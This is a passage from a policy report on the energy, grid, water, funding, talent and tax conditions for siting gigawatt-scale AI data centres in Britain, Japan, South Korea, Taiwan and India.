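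A one-gigawatt campus that used only evaporative cooling would consume about 21 million litres of water a day, or 0.4 percent of that shortfall. That is around 0.8 percent of what Thames Water delivers, and the campus's demand would peak during hot, dry weather. The growth zone at Culham is near Abingdon, where Thames Water plans a large reservoir that it does not expect to finish until about 2040.

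Britain's mild climate makes it fairly easy for data centres to limit their water use with dry cooling. The Treasury wants new sites to achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better, which allows for the electricity used by the extra fans. It also recommends "closed loop" water systems, but this does not rule out evaporative towers. Data centres that want additional government help will have to publish their water use every year, so residents should be able to check it.

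### Research in London, computers abroad

DeepMind's history shows that a lab can keep its researchers in one country and most of its computers in another. Researchers start training runs over a network and rarely need to see the machines. Google is only now adding its first wholly owned data centre in Britain, a £790m site at Waltham Cross, just north of London (Shepherd, 2026, *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*). That is about half a percent of the $205bn Google may invest worldwide in 2026 alone. Google found it harder to divide the research team between London and California.

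The arrangement leaves Britain exposed if Washington ever restricts foreign researchers' access to American data centres, because Britain could not replace them. Its most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Colossus 2 has roughly 270 times as much computing power.

Britain also has less leverage than a country that houses data centres. The host countries Leicht describes could shut down a site, but British ministers cannot stop researchers from resigning or moving to California. Ministers could try to use export controls to stop Google from transferring technology out of London, but Google could then do its next project elsewhere. To keep the researchers, the government has to rely mainly on visas, taxes and making London a good place to work.

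The researchers also have some influence. Roughly 300 DeepMind employees in London have supported a union drive over the company's military contracts, FutureSearch reports, and a recognised union could represent up to 1,000. Hassabis had more influence than any of them and used it to keep the lab in London, but Kavukcuoglu, who now makes the daily decisions, works in Mountain View.

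## Japan

Japan's main strength is capital. SoftBank Group, the Tokyo investment company behind the planned sites in northern France, had invested $64.6bn in OpenAI by October 2026 and owned about 13 percent of it, according to 每日经济新闻's *软银上半财年由盈转亏，OpenAI累计投资达646亿美元* (2026). That sum could pay for two one-gigawatt campuses, but very little of SoftBank's AI money has gone into data centres in Japan.

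### Where SoftBank's money goes

SoftBank borrows heavily to make these investments. It raised a record $56.5bn between July and September, as 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Its loans secured on shares in the chip designer Arm rose to about $25bn. Financing costs for the quarter more than doubled to ¥462bn (about $2.9bn at ¥160 to the dollar), and the company lost ¥1.1tn. SoftBank needs its holdings to gain value faster than its debts accumulate interest. Its OpenAI stake has done so thus far. At the $1.25tn valuation reported for OpenAI's latest funding round, a 13 percent stake would be worth about $160bn.

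SoftBank also builds data centres in the United States. In the same quarter it lost $3.7bn on advance payments for equipment after its plans changed, including those for a large site in Pike County, Ohio. It may get up to $2.1bn back as rebates on later purchases. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said competition for power and generating equipment had forced SoftBank to order before settling the specifications.

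The Japanese government encourages investment in America, and promised $550bn of it under a tariff deal with Washington. The industry ministry's December 2025 budget summary (経済産業省, 2025) lists ¥1.78tn in bonds to strengthen the state insurer that covers those investments, and ¥1.24tn for AI and chips in Japan. The two sums are not equivalent, because the insurer may never need to cash the bonds. One of the first projects under the deal is a gas power complex of about nine gigawatts in Ohio, which a SoftBank subsidiary will run, and no AI site in Japan is close to that size.

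Japan could house American labs' computers or build a lab of its own, and its government is funding a limited version of such a lab. Both options are more realistic than moving OpenAI to Tokyo, which SoftBank cannot do with its 13 percent stake.

### The ¥1 trillion model project

The money goes to Noetra, a company that SoftBank's telecoms subsidiary founded with Sony, NEC and Honda. The government plans to give it about ¥1tn ($6.2bn) over five years, starting with ¥387.3bn for the fiscal year to March 2027. That first instalment is less than SoftBank Group's financing costs for a single quarter, but it is more than three-quarters of the government's whole AI budget for the year, which 内閣府's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts at ¥502.7bn.

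By late 2026 the government had committed only this instalment, 39 percent of the maximum. Noetra has probably spent much less, because the award dates from 30 June and construction of its main computing site starts only in April 2027. The ministry's plan, 経済産業省's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), makes the rest conditional on progress. Experts check the project every quarter and decide every six months whether to support the next budget. For fiscal 2027 the ministry has requested ¥2tn for AI, semiconductors and robots together, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026).

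Noetra has 44 investors. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* says Noetra will begin on rented Japanese computers and then build a site with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, the generation after the GB200. The site should open in June 2028 at Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026).

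A Rubin chip has the computing power of roughly four to nine H100s, depending on the numerical precision required. The site would therefore match between 110,000 and 240,000 H100s and need about 100 MW. Colossus 2 already has at least six times as much computing power. The entire ¥1tn would cover less than two months of Anthropic's current compute bill.

The government does not expect Noetra to catch the leading labs. The ministry's first aim is a model about as good as the open ones that Japanese companies already use. By fiscal 2030, Noetra hopes to have a model that understands physical space well enough to guide robots and factories. Asia Times reports that Noetra is not trying to compete with OpenAI, and quotes Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, on the danger that a foreign government could suddenly restrict an AI that runs a production line. That fear is reasonable given the June order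 against Anthropic.

内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026) also argues that competition in AI is shifting from learning at scale from the web towards combining AI with data from factories, hospitals and building sites, where Japan is strong. Japanese manufacturers have data that American labs lack, though they would have to share it without giving trade secrets to competitors. However, the leading labs' compute bills have kept growing very quickly, so scale evidently still matters to them. Noetra could succeed at robotics and still leave Japan dependent on foreign labs for the most capable general models.

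### Two grids and few reactors

Japan burns imported fuel for around two-thirds of its electricity. A one-gigawatt campus running on an efficient gas plant would need about 730,000 tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, or roughly 11 tanker cargoes. At $12 per million British thermal units, the fuel would cost about $450m a year, several times what an American operator with pipeline gas would pay. Developers can run on-site turbines only where they can get gas from an import terminal.

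Nuclear power would reduce the need for fuel. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and now has 33 that could operate. By early 2026 utilities had restarted 15 of them, an average of about three every two years since the first restart in August 2015. Each restart needs the regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of local politicians. The latest, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, is the first that Tokyo's utility has restarted since the disaster. A one-gigawatt campus would use about two-thirds of that reactor's typical output.

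Thirteen of the 15 reactors are in western Japan, and most of their electricity cannot reach Tokyo. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators and Osaka bought American ones, so the grid runs at 50 hertz in eastern Japan and 60 hertz in the west. Power can cross the boundary only through converter stations, which turn it into direct current and back. The stations can carry 2.1 GW, a little over 1 percent of national peak demand, and grid companies are expanding them to 3 GW by March 2028.

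Most data centres are on the crowded side of this boundary. Japan has roughly 2 GW of operating data centres, well over four-fifths of it around Tokyo and Osaka. Many of the largest are at Inzai, east of Tokyo, which has firm ground and is close to the capital and the landing points of undersea cables. Tokyo's grid company opened a large new substation there in 2024, but a large new user can still wait five to ten years to connect. The national grid coordinator forecast in early 2025 that new data centres and chip factories would add about 7 GW to peak demand by fiscal 2034.

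Electricity prices are a smaller problem. A campus would pay about 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour near Tokyo and 10 on the southern island of Kyushu, estimated in the same way as the European prices above. Its yearly bill would be about $730m near Tokyo or $610m on Kyushu, compared with $520m in the United States. The price includes a levy of around ¥4 (2.5 cents) per kilowatt-hour to support renewable power.

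### Steering data centres to Hokkaido and Kyushu

The government wants developers to build where electricity is available instead of waiting for new lines to Tokyo. It calls this "watt-bit" coordination, because optical fibre can carry data to the cities more cheaply than cables can carry power. The communications ministry lists spreading data centres around the country in this way among its priorities for 2027. Grid companies publish maps of spare capacity, and the industry ministry subsidises some sites outside the big cities.

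SoftBank is building one of its main domestic data centres at Tomakomai, on the cold northern island of Hokkaido. It budgeted ¥65bn for the first stage, of which the state offered up to ¥30bn. The site will open with about 50 MW and could later exceed 300 MW. A gigawatt would be harder to supply, because it equals almost a fifth of the island's peak demand. The link to the main island carries only 900 MW, and Hokkaido's nuclear plant has been shut since 2012. The plant's operator hopes to restart one 912 MW reactor in 2027.

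Kyushu is more promising. All four of its remaining reactors are running again, and it has so much solar power that its grid company regularly orders solar farms to switch off. In fiscal 2023 they lost about 1.3 TWh this way, nearly all of it around midday. That is a fifth of what a one-gigawatt campus would use in a year, and the campus would have to compete with new chip factories for the rest of its power.

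| Site | Developer | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inzai, near Tokyo | AirTrunk | just over 300 MW when complete | Partly open |
| Sakai, near Osaka | SoftBank's telecoms company | about 150 MW at first | Converting a former screen factory |
| Sakai | Noetra | about 100 MW (estimate) | Construction from April 2027 |
| Tomakomai, Hokkaido | SoftBank's telecoms company | 50 MW, later over 300 MW | First stage under construction |
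| Tsukuba, near Tokyo | Goodman | up to 1 GW | Starting with about 50 MW |
| Nanto, Toyama | GigaStream | up to 3.1 GW | Proposed |

AirTrunk's Inzai campus is the largest single site already open. Nanto would be far larger, but its developer would have to find tenants and power.

### Earthquakes and cooling water

About a fifth of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more happen in or around Japan. Operators put data centres on rubber bearings so that the buildings move less than the ground, and these bearings have a good record. The grid is harder to protect. In September 2018 an earthquake near Tomakomai shut down a coal plant that was then the largest power station running in Hokkaido. All of the island's 2.95 million customers lost power, and most got it back within two days. Sakai is on the coast of Osaka Bay, where a major earthquake in the Nankai Trough could also cause a tsunami.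 Insurers and lenders will want a lab to keep copies of its work elsewhere, but the risk has not stopped American cloud companies from building in Japan.

Water is less of a constraint in Japan than in Spain or southern England. A one-gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation would consume about half a percent of the water Tokyo's waterworks supply. Humid summers make evaporative cooling less effective in most of the country, but Hokkaido is cold enough for dry cooling nearly all year.

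### The domestic developers

Sakana AI is Japan's best-known AI start-up. Two former Google researchers and a business executive founded it in Tokyo in 2023. Investors valued it at about $2.65bn in a November 2025 funding round, a tenth of Mistral's recent valuation. It specialises in methods that need relatively little computing, and its Fugu service, released in June, divides a task among other companies' models and combines the results.

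Sakana says Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at some planning and coding tasks. According to Asia Times, it is much slower and can cost five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Because Fugu coordinates other companies' models, its results do not show that Sakana can train a comparable model itself. Fugu offers some protection from an order like June's because it can switch to another supplier, but it would lose much of its ability if Washington restricted all the leading American models.

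Preferred Networks, founded in 2014, designs its own accelerators and models. It raised ¥19bn (about $120m) at the end of 2024. Its newest model, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, is optimised for Japanese and reportedly costs less than half as much as comparable foreign ones. The company plans to release its next processors in 2027 and to test robots with Toyota. It has also invested in Noetra and is lending it engineers.

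SoftBank's telecoms company has far more hardware, with over 10,000 Nvidia accelerators by mid-2025. By then its model team had also built a Japanese model with about 460 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. NTT, Japan's largest telecoms company, built a much smaller model, tsuzumi 2, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single accelerator. That suits a hospital or city office that wants to keep its records on its own premises. Honda's list of Noetra's major participants does not include NTT, so even the national project does not unite all the main teams.

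None of these companies has trained a model near the frontier. Noetra's initial target of matching today's open models suggests that the government sees a similar gap.

Since 2019, Japanese copyright law has generally let companies copy works to train AI without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Leicht wants other allies to offer labs similar freedom.

### Researchers, pay and visas

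Japan produces about a third as many new doctorates per head as Britain or Germany, and has few people who have trained a very large model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Noetra planned to hire about 100 AI engineers. Noetra will also borrow engineers from its member companies. Together they could be enough for a focused robotics team, but not for a general-purpose lab on Anthropic's scale.

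A senior AI engineer at a large Japanese company might earn ¥15m to ¥20m a year, or $95,000 to $125,000. Anthropic's staff cost nearly $1.3m each, including shares. The weak yen has widened the gap, since ¥20m was worth about $180,000 in 2021. Sakana can offer its own shares, but a company that pays by seniority would find it hard to pay one researcher ten times as much as a department head.

Immigration rules are fairly generous to well-paid specialists. Under a scheme introduced in 2023, a researcher or engineer with a master's degree and an income of at least ¥20m can get highly skilled status without the usual points test, and can apply for permanent residence after a year. Almost anyone transferring from an American lab would qualify. Many people Japanese companies might hire from abroad would earn too little, but they could still use the points system. Recent graduates of leading universities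 can also come for up to two years to look for work.

### The grid as the first limit

The grid connection is the first limit on a gigawatt site in Japan. SoftBank raised enough money in one quarter to pay for more than one site of that size, and it can hire foreign engineers to run the machines, but it cannot get a gigawatt connection near Tokyo this decade. Its Japanese sites start at 50 to 150 MW, while it has promised 3.1 GW in northern France by 2031.

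SoftBank's decisions to build abroad do not by themselves prove that power is the obstacle in Japan, because it has other reasons to do so, such as OpenAI's needs and the tariff deal. The waits for grid connections at Inzai and the limited transmission capacity between regions are stronger evidence. A developer that chose Kyushu and secured a connection soon could plausibly have a gigawatt running in the early 2030s, most likely for an American tenant. Noetra's ¥1tn would pay for only about a fifth of such a campus.

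## South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel, as Japan does, but they make parts that every frontier lab needs. Korean companies supply most of the memory in AI accelerators, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the accelerators themselves. Many people in both places hope that supplying these parts will get them more chips than other countries receive, or give them some influence over where labs build. Supplying memory has probably helped South Korea get Nvidia's chips earlier. Neither place has a large AI data centre yet.

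### Memory, processors and servers

An accelerator calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips, joining them with thousands of vertical wires and placing the stacks next to the processor. Each Nvidia B200 accelerator has eight stacks. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

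TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, and usually packages them with their memory. Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers, partly in factories abroad. If shipments from either South Korea or Taiwan stopped, the big American data centres would keep running, but their owners could barely expand them.

### How much bargaining power the parts bring

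Neither government owns the finished accelerators. SK Hynix sells memory to Nvidia, TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia decides who can buy the accelerators. A government that wanted a bigger share would have to threaten to block exports. Taiwan made such a threat in September 2025, after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's office there. It announced that companies would need permission to sell chips to South Africa, then suspended the rule within days to allow talks. A similar threat against the United States would be far riskier, because both Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support.

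Washington also has the stronger legal position. Chip factories everywhere use American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers use American software from Synopsys and Cadence. US export law covers many chips made with these tools, even if the chips never enter the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC by letter to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and TSMC complied. The next month the department issued a rule restricting sales of HBM to China, including HBM from Korean factories. A Taiwanese lab that designed its own accelerator and had TSMC make it in Taiwan would still depend on American tools.

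OpenAI's dealings with Korea are a good test of what a country can get in return for supplying memory chips. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate programme, which might need up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, a large part of world output. OpenAI also agreed to develop data centres in Korea with Samsung and SK. The first two are to start at about 20 MW each, which together is about 5 percent of the power OpenAI's computers have at Abilene.

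The parts give both governments bargaining power in trade talks, but Korea still promised to invest $350bn in the United States, and Taiwanese companies $250bn, in return for lower tariffs. Neither government got an exemption from the June order against Anthropic.

### Korea's 260,000 accelerators

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Korea in October 2025 and promised it 260,000 accelerators. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government would each get 50,000, and the internet company Naver would get 60,000, according to Nam's *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (2026).

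If all the promised accelerators were GB200s, they would need about 540 MW and provide as much computing power as around 650,000 H100s. That is less than New Carlisle has, and five buyers will split it. The Koreans have to pay for the servers, which would cost about $14bn at Epoch AI's average. The promise is valuable mainly because accelerators are scarce. But the United Arab Emirates, which makes neither memory nor processors, reached a preliminary agreement in May 2025 to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Money and spare power seem to matter at least as much as a role in the supply chain.

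By mid-November 2026 the Korean government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, or 42 percent of its own share, and expected the rest by early 2027. CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that 10,000 accelerators funded by an earlier supplementary budget were in use.

Huang resigned on 12 November, which raised doubts about the remaining deliveries. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that some would be lost. The Korean science ministry met Nvidia the next day and said the whole plan would go ahead. Nvidia also has money at stake, having paid about $1bn on 6 November for 4.13 percent of Naver, which will need roughly $3.3bn of servers to use its allocation.

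Huang had said earlier in the year that Nvidia had no formal legal contract with TSMC either, after 30 years of business. TSMC may therefore be freer to give its capacity to someone else than outsiders assume. But doing so would anger one of its largest customers and would not directly benefit the Taiwanese government.

### The contest for a national model

South Korea has ordered accelerators and has several companies that can train large models. In June 2025 the government launched a contest among these companies to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government gives the teams accelerators and drops the weakest after each round.

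| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Naver, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research selected |
| January 2026 | Naver and NC AI eliminated |
| February 2026 | Motif Technologies added |
| August 2026 | Motif eliminated |
| February 2027 | Two finalists due |

Naver's elimination surprised many people because the company was one of the country's most experienced developers. Its model used a component from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the ministry ruled that this broke the requirement to build the model independently.

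Motif's elimination was stranger, because it came last overall despite leading on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that its model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users for 25, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Officials said Motif did worse on usability. They also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the test, and it found no evidence of that. Motif objected, but by October the contest was continuing without it. Judging usability is sensible if the aim is a model for offices and factories, but it is an odd way to choose a team that is supposed to catch up with Anthropic.

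The support is also small. Each of the three remaining teams is apparently getting about 1,000 accelerators for six months, which the ministry values at 40bn won ($30m).

The government has more or less conceded that the contest will not produce a frontier model. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now wants the contestants to get closer to the open models used worldwide. A separate frontier programme will start in March 2027 with 4.7tn won ($3.5bn). Officials decided they needed it after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast the leading labs were moving.

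Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that South Korea needs both the frontier programme and the older contest, because companies and public bodies would use whichever model is better. That seems right if the frontier programme succeeds. But $3.5bn would buy only about 92 MW of IT power, or 44,000 GB200s, with nothing left for salaries. The older contest may well be more useful, because hospitals and ministries can use a decent model that runs on Korean machines.

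### Korean money and researchers

The state has far more money for investment than for these model projects. Its National Growth Fund is meant to provide 150tn won ($112bn) over five years, half of it from private sources, with about 30tn won ($22bn) for AI. The AI portion would cover 70 percent of the cost of a single one-gigawatt campus, but the fund has to support chip makers, start-ups and data centres across the country, and much of its money is lent.

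South Korea has trouble keeping its AI researchers. The Bank of Korea estimated that about 11,000 Korean AI specialists, or 16 percent of the total, worked abroad in 2024. It also estimated that AI skills add about 6 percent to a worker's pay in Korea, compared with 25 percent in the United States. A Korean lab would have to pay much more than local companies usually do.

### Sites far from Seoul

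The largest AI data centre under construction is at Ulsan, an industrial city on the south-east coast. SK Group and Amazon started building it in August 2025. SK says the site will have 60,000 accelerators, but its 103 MW would power only about 49,000 GB200s, so some may be smaller chips.

| Site | Developer | Power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | SK Group, Amazon | 41 MW in 2027, 103 MW in 2029 | 60,000 promised |
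| National AI Computing Center, Haenam | Samsung-led group | about 40 MW at first | 15,000 at first |
| South-west | OpenAI, SK | about 20 MW at first | up to 9,500 (estimate) |
| Pohang | OpenAI, Samsung | about 20 MW at first | up to 9,500 (estimate) |
| Haenam, private project | Fir Hills | up to 3 GW | none announced |

None of these sites is near Seoul, although Seoul and its surroundings use about 40 percent of the country's electricity and have most of its existing data centres. The big power stations are on the coasts, and the lines from there to the capital are full. Since 2023 the state-controlled grid company, KEPCO, has been allowed to refuse new users of 5 MW or more if they would strain the grid.

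New transmission lines take a long time because villages and towns along the route object. KEPCO needed 21 years to complete a 345-kilovolt line south of the capital, which opened in April 2025, more than 12 years late. A bigger line from the east coast to Seoul was due in 2019 but has been delayed by more than six years. The city of Hanam, at the Seoul end, refused a permit for the line's converter station until an appeals panel overruled the decision. Meanwhile, coal plants on the east coast run well below capacity. The chip factories planned at Yongin will also compete for any extra power that reaches the capital region, and they are expected to need about 15 GW eventually.

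A gigawatt campus therefore makes sense only near the power stations. The south-west has a large nuclear plant and so much solar power that KEPCO has put off connecting most new solar farms there until about the end of 2031. A data centre there could use some of the electricity that the grid cannot carry to other regions, but it would still need nuclear or gas power at night. Ulsan has gas plants, a port and several reactors along the coast, and SK's chairman has said he wants to expand the site to a gigawatt.

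Electricity would cost about 13.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, or $820m a year for the campus, which is $300m more than in the United States. A lack of water is unlikely to stop a coastal site that uses dry cooling or seawater. Inland reservoirs are less dependable, and the government declared a disaster in August 2025 when the east-coast city of Gangneung nearly ran out of water.

Electricity transmission is the first binding constraint in Korea. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, even a 100 MW site typically takes 40 months to get power. A developer that chose Ulsan or the south-west in 2027 could plausibly have a gigawatt running in 2031 or 2032. Around Seoul, it would probably have to wait until the late 2030s. An American company looks like the most likely tenant, because no Korean lab could use that much capacity.

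### Taiwan after nuclear power

Taiwan shut its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the far south, in May 2025. The governing party had promised a "nuclear-free homeland" and let each reactor close when its 40-year licence ran out. Gas, nearly all of which arrives by ship, now generates about half of the electricity. The war with Iran has made gas more expensive. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 the state power company, Taipower, had paid over NT$70bn ($2.15bn) more for gas than it would have at prewar prices.

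Taiwanese voters backed a return to nuclear power on 28 November, by 62 percent to 38, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The opposition parties that proposed the referendum argued that chip makers and AI needed the electricity. The vote does not by itself restart any reactors. The cabinet said it respected the result and would speed up renewable energy.

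Taiwan's legislature had already extended the maximum life of a reactor to 60 years, and Taipower applied in March to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that the company still has to inspect the plant, check its ageing parts and reassess the earthquake risk. The economy minister has said the plant could run again as soon as 2028. Its two reactors can together produce about 1.9 GW, so either one could nearly supply a gigawatt campus at full load.

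Until then, Taiwan has little spare generating capacity in the evening, when solar output stops but factories keep running. On some evenings in April 2024, Taipower's operating reserve fell below 5 percent. In March 2022, a fault at a single large power station cut power to about 5.5 million households.

### The 5 MW limit in the north

Data centres used less than 1 percent of Taiwan's electricity in April 2026, but they strained regional grids and substations, according to The Reporter's *Taiwan's Data Centers Still Use Less Than 1% of the Island's Electricity* (2026). The north consumes more electricity than it generates. No large data centres have been approved there since September 2023, according to local media cited in Bloomberg's *Taiwan says power issues prevent new large data centers in north* (2024). Taipower (2025) confirmed that it had suspended applications for 5 MW or more north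 of Taoyuan and was steering developers to central and southern Taiwan.

That limit may loosen beside power stations. The city of Taoyuan wants an AI computing centre next to the large Datan gas plant, and the economy minister said in July that easing the restriction there would be no problem (CNA's *曾文生：桃、基若提AI資料中心專區規劃 可合作設置* (2026)). Nvidia's planned Taipei headquarters is another test. It has pushed expected demand in the area to 240 MW (Liu's *Nvidia's Taipei hub pushes power demand to 240MW* (2026)), and Taipower will presumably find a way to supply it.

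In southern Taiwan, data centres have to compete with TSMC and its suppliers for power. Taipower expects the Southern Taiwan Science Park to need about 4 GW in 2031, or 9 percent of Taiwan's power use (Liu 2026, *Taiwan's power density tops Japan, South Korea*). If the government had to choose, it would be foolish to favour a data centre over the chip factories that make Taiwan important.

TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Taiwan's economy ministry knows of applications for 1.1 to 1.2 GW of AI data centres up to 2035 and has reserved capacity for another 2 to 3 GW. A one-gigawatt campus would nearly double the expected total and use a third to a half of the reserve. The ministry's overall forecast may also be too low. Taipei Times (2025) noted with some concern that the ministry cut its estimate of yearly growth in electricity use from 2.8 to 1.7 percent just as new chip factories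 and data centres were about to open.

Taiwan's present sites are tiny by comparison. Foxconn and Nvidia are developing a data centre that will have 27 MW at first, enough for about 13,000 GB200s, and 100 MW later. The national cloud computing centre in Tainan, one of the government's ten AI infrastructure projects, has about 15 MW and 1,900 accelerators. There is little public money for more. In April 2026 the digital ministry started a scheme that gives tax breaks to private companies that build and own computing centres (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects*).

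Taiwan has no domestic lab that needs a gigawatt of power. Foxconn trained its FoxBrain model in about four weeks on 120 H100s, fewer chips than its factories can put into servers in a day. Taiwan's engineers excel at making hardware, and the best-paid jobs are also in hardware.

### Water and the 2021 drought

Taiwan gets plenty of rain, but its rivers are short and steep and its reservoirs are small, so it relies on typhoons to fill them. None made landfall in 2020, and the following spring brought the worst drought in over 50 years. The government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland and told large factories in some areas to cut their water use, in some cases by 15 percent or more. TSMC brought in water by lorry and kept producing.

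Chip makers have since become less exposed to drought. TSMC recycles most of the water in its factories and takes treated waste water from new treatment plants in the south. A gigawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation would consume around an eighth as much water as TSMC's Taiwanese factories used at the time of the drought. The campus could also use treated waste water or dry cooling, although dry cooling works less well in Taiwan's hot summers. If it used fresh water, farmers who lost a planting season to keep the factories running would have good reason to object.

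### Blockade, and what it does to a campus

China claims Taiwan, and in December 2025 its forces rehearsed a blockade of the island's main ports. Taiwan normally stores only about 11 days' worth of liquefied natural gas. If tankers stopped coming, the government would have to ration electricity within a week or two, and a foreign company's data centre would be one of the easier things to switch off. Restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant would help somewhat, since a reactor runs for about 18 months between refuellings. A blockade could also cut the undersea cables that connect the data centre to its users abroad.

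South Korea also has a hostile neighbour, but Ulsan and the south-west are hundreds of kilometres from the border, and about 28,500 American troops are stationed in the country. South Korea gets around 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear reactors. A lender would see a real but probably tolerable risk.

In Taiwan, the first binding constraint is electricity that is available at night and near the site. Taipower takes about two years to provide a dedicated 161-kilovolt line, according to *AI data center boom in Taiwan faces power, high-voltage line hurdles* (Liu, 2026). A one-gigawatt campus would need several of these lines or a higher-voltage connection. If the Maanshan nuclear plant restarts on time, a campus in the south is technically possible in the early to mid-2030s. Its electricity would cost about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $800m a year.

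A frontier lab seems to have little reason to build in Taiwan. A war could destroy the roughly $32bn of buildings and machines the company would put there, and the same war would stop TSMC from making replacement chips.

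## India

India makes almost none of the advanced chips that South Korea and Taiwan supply, but American companies have promised to invest far more in data centres there than in either. By February 2026 nearly $70bn of investment was under way and about $90bn more had been announced, according to IANS's *Budget 2026–27 fuels India's rise as a global hub for cloud*. But India had only about 1.5 GW of data centres running at the end of 2025. About half of that capacity is around Mumbai, and most of the total serves ordinary cloud customers. India's own AI developers are tiny, and the whole budget of the government's AI programme would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about ten days.

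### The American projects

Amazon and Microsoft already run large data centres in India. The other projects in this table are under construction or exist only as agreements.

| Project | Power | Money | Latest known stage | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | about 1 GW | $15bn | Earthworks | 2028 |
| Reliance, for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | not disclosed | Agreement, June 2026 | mid-2028 |
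| Reliance, own site, Jamnagar | 120 MW at first, gigawatts later | part of $110bn over seven years | Under construction | planned for late 2026 |
| Microsoft, mainly Hyderabad | not disclosed | $17.5bn, 2026–2029 | Expanding | planned for 2026 |
| Amazon, mainly Mumbai and Hyderabad | not disclosed | part of $35bn by 2030 | Expanding | in stages |
| OpenAI, with Tata | 100 MW, perhaps 1 GW later | not disclosed | Agreement, February 2026 | no firm date |

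Amazon's $35bn also covers its warehouses and other businesses, so the data-centre share is smaller.

Google's project at Visakhapatnam, a port on the east coast, is the most advanced of the gigawatt plans. The Indian conglomerate Adani is building it, and Reuters journalists who visited in early August saw a stripped and terraced hillside, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). The budget looks low for a gigawatt. In Epoch AI's cost model, the buildings and utility works would cost $10bn, and the remainder would buy less than a quarter of the computers. Google designs its own accelerators and pays less for them than Nvidia's customers pay for theirs, but it will probably still fill the site gradually or spend more later.

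Reliance, an energy and telecoms group, has a smaller but firmer commitment from Meta, which will lease the 168 MW site at Jamnagar on the west coast. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reports that Reliance promised to deliver it within two years, with an option to expand. Meta says the site will support its AI computing worldwide, so the arrangement is housing in the strict sense.

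### A tax holiday until 2047

A foreign cloud company that serves customers worldwide from servers in India would normally risk Indian tax officials claiming a share of its global profits. The 2026 budget removed that risk by exempting income from foreign customers for 21 years, until the tax year 2046–47. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

The Indian data centre also pays tax. It is often a subsidiary of the company it serves, and the two could set an artificially low price for its services, so the government offers a "safe harbour". This is a fixed profit margin that tax officials generally accept without a detailed audit, as the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) explains. The government's press office, PIB, gives the margin as 15 percent.

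If a subsidiary owned a one-gigawatt campus with costs of $5.5bn a year, mostly from the chips losing value, it would declare a profit of $825m and pay about $200m in tax at India's usual corporate rate of around 25 percent. That is close to what Alberta expects from Meta's campus. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site brings in nearly $200m a month, so the tax would be only about 1 percent of what the one-gigawatt campus might earn in a year. India is therefore giving up most of the tax revenue that Leicht hopes host countries will collect.

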